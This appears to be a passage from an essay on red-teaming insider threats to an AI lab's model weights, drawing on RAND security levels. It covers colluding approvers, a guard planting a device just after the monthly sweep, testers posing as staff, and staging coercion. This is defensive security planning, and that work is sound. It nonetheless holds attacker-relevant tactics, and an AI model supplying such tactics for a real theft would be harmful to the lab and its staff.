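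A colleague's actions after refusing matter as much as the refusal. Suppose each of ten possible approvers has a 10% chance of signing without checking. An insider who asks them one by one has a 65% chance of getting a signature if nobody mentions the requests. If the first refusal triggers a report that stops further attempts, the chance falls to 10%. The control team should therefore have the player ask a second colleague after the first refuses, and record whether the two colleagues tell each other about the requests.

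For SL4, RAND also suggests a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect. The delay is meant to stop an attacker who controls several employees' devices from proposing and approving a change overnight. The engineer's start can test this too, if the control team gives the player a second employee's account and lets the player propose a harmless change late on a Friday.

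A test that starts with one recruited engineer cannot show whether 20 is the right number of people to allow to request copies of the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. If each person had a 1% chance of being recruited in a given year, the chance of at least one recruit would be about 18% with 20 people and 63% with 100. The test would give the same result in both cases because it assumes that an engineer has already been recruited.

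### The guard and the inspection calendar

A guard has no login and may know little about AI, but he can open doors. RAND explains that cleaning or maintenance staff can be useful to an attacker if they can enter the room, even if their work has nothing to do with the sensitive system. In one of its examples, a group posing as overnight cleaners installed keystroke recorders at a London bank.

At SL3, RAND recommends at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the servers, frequent sweeps for intruders, and a thorough search for unauthorised devices about once a month. An outsider who plants a device on a random day has about two weeks, on average, before the next search. A real guard would know the search dates and could plant it the day after a search, leaving almost a month, so the player should receive those dates too. The test device needs only to signal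 that someone has connected it, so it poses no danger to the laboratory's systems.

If the guard's device stays in place for a month, the laboratory has found a serious weakness in its physical security. But this does not show that the weights could be stolen, because the data may be encrypted and the ports disabled. The most useful follow-up would be to give the testers whatever connection the device made and see how far they can get.

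### Who should play the insider

The laboratory can give a tester an account for a made-up employee, hire a tester as an employee, or ask a real employee to follow a script.

The made-up account is the fastest and safest choice. The control team can copy a real researcher's permissions, limit them to the decoy and close the account on the last day. This works well for the researcher's start, because a limit on outgoing data should treat every account the same. It works badly for the engineer's start, where a colleague may refuse a request only because it comes from a stranger, and might have approved it from someone he had known for three years. A new account also has no history.

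A tester who is hired as staff has to get through the interviews and background checks, so the laboratory also learns how well these work. Over several months, the tester builds up an ordinary record and gets to know people. RAND's ratings suggest that this is worth testing if the laboratory fears states, since planted candidates had a 40–60% chance of success at OC4 and more than 80% at OC5. Several objections apply to research jobs:

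- The tester must be good enough at machine learning to be hired.
- It could take years to become one of the 20 people who can request copies.
- A hired tester will learn real secrets. The laboratory can close an account, but it can't make someone forget an unpublished training method.
- Colleagues who find out that their new friend was a tester may be slower to trust the security team, which needs them to report their worries.

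These objections are much weaker if the tester takes a job as a guard or contractor, because the training is shorter, the work reveals little about the research, and the tester has access from the first shift.

A real employee following a script is the most convincing stand-in for a recruited or coerced engineer. The employee's account has years of history, the employee knows what copying is routine, and the colleague who provides the second signature knows and perhaps likes them. But the employee also learns which thefts go unnoticed, so the exercise could train a future thief. The laboratory can reduce this risk by fixing each weakness before telling the employee what the defenders missed. It could also choose a volunteer without access to the real weights, although that person would know less about the job.

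The script makes the test less realistic because a real thief chooses when to act, perhaps in a week when the strictest approver is on holiday. Within safety limits, a laboratory can let the volunteer choose the method and timing, as MITRE did with Elicit's players. The volunteer needs a letter from the control team in case a guard calls the police, and the right to stop at any time without giving a reason. The approvers need protection too, because if managers punish an approver who signed without checking, others will treat the next test as a trap.

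### Why fear is so hard to stage

A tester can imitate most of what a bribed employee does, because copying a file for money looks much like copying it for a test. A coerced employee is harder to imitate because their behaviour depends partly on fear. Volunteers who have agreed to a fake threat know that their families are safe, so they do not feel that fear. Staff who have not agreed might feel it, but the laboratory would then be threatening its own employees.

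The effect of fear on an employee's behavior is also hard to predict. Frightened employees might make mistakes that expose them, or follow instructions more carefully than a greedy thief would. They might do the job badly on purpose, or leave clues hoping a colleague will ask what is wrong. MITRE's volunteers played employees in financial trouble, so the experiments offer little guidance on employees under threat.

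The three ways of playing an insider differ in how much of recruitment or coercion they can represent. A made-up account shows only what a coerced engineer could hand over. A hired tester adds little, since people who threaten staff look for someone with a family or a secret, and the tester's cover story has neither. A real employee could act out distress by working odd hours, avoiding friends and dropping hints. Colleagues sometimes notice such signs. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report that in almost 40% of convicted employee theft cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. But the act would worry friends needlessly, and a supervisor who later learns that it was an exercise may ignore the next employee who is really in trouble.

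A test can't reproduce a coerced employee's fear, so the laboratory could instead test what happens when an employee asks for help. RAND describes how an attacker can gain a hold over an employee in steps. The attacker persuades the employee to break a small rule, perhaps by copying one harmless file, then threatens to reveal it unless the employee does more. An employee who confesses at this point has done little damage, and the laboratory could still help.

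RAND suggests that laboratories might tell staff they will aggressively prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files, even through negligence. This may deter thieves, but it could also make confessions less likely, because an employee who has copied one file may expect that telling the security team will lead to prosecution. For lost laptops, RAND instead recommends making reporting very easy and blaming nobody. A laboratory could extend that approach to people who report a threat early.

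A volunteer playing a coerced employee could phone the security desk at night and say, "I copied a file as a favour, and now the man is threatening me." The control team would note whether someone qualified answered, whether they asked if the caller was safe, and how many people had heard the story by morning. The laboratory fails the test if its first response is a disciplinary meeting. The person on the desk should learn afterwards that the call was a test, and the volunteer should not use the name of a real colleague.

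The laboratory can also make threats less useful by ensuring that no single engineer can remove the weights. Testers can check this from an ordinary account, without acting out a threat. An attacker could still threaten two people, and coercion may then be more dangerous than bribery. If half of employees offered a bribe report it, but only one in five of those threatened do, and each decides independently, the chance that neither of two employees reports the approach is 25% for bribery and 64% for threats.

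| Employees the attacker must win over | Nobody reports a bribe | Nobody reports a threat |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 80% |
| Two | 25% | 64% |
| Three | 12.5% | 51% |

With these invented figures, requiring more signatures helps much less against threats than against bribes. Choosing the approver at random may work better. If the system picks one of 20 colleagues for each request, and an attacker has frightened one of them, each request has a one in 20 chance of going to that person. Testers can check this control by sending several requests from a made-up account and trying to influence who receives them.
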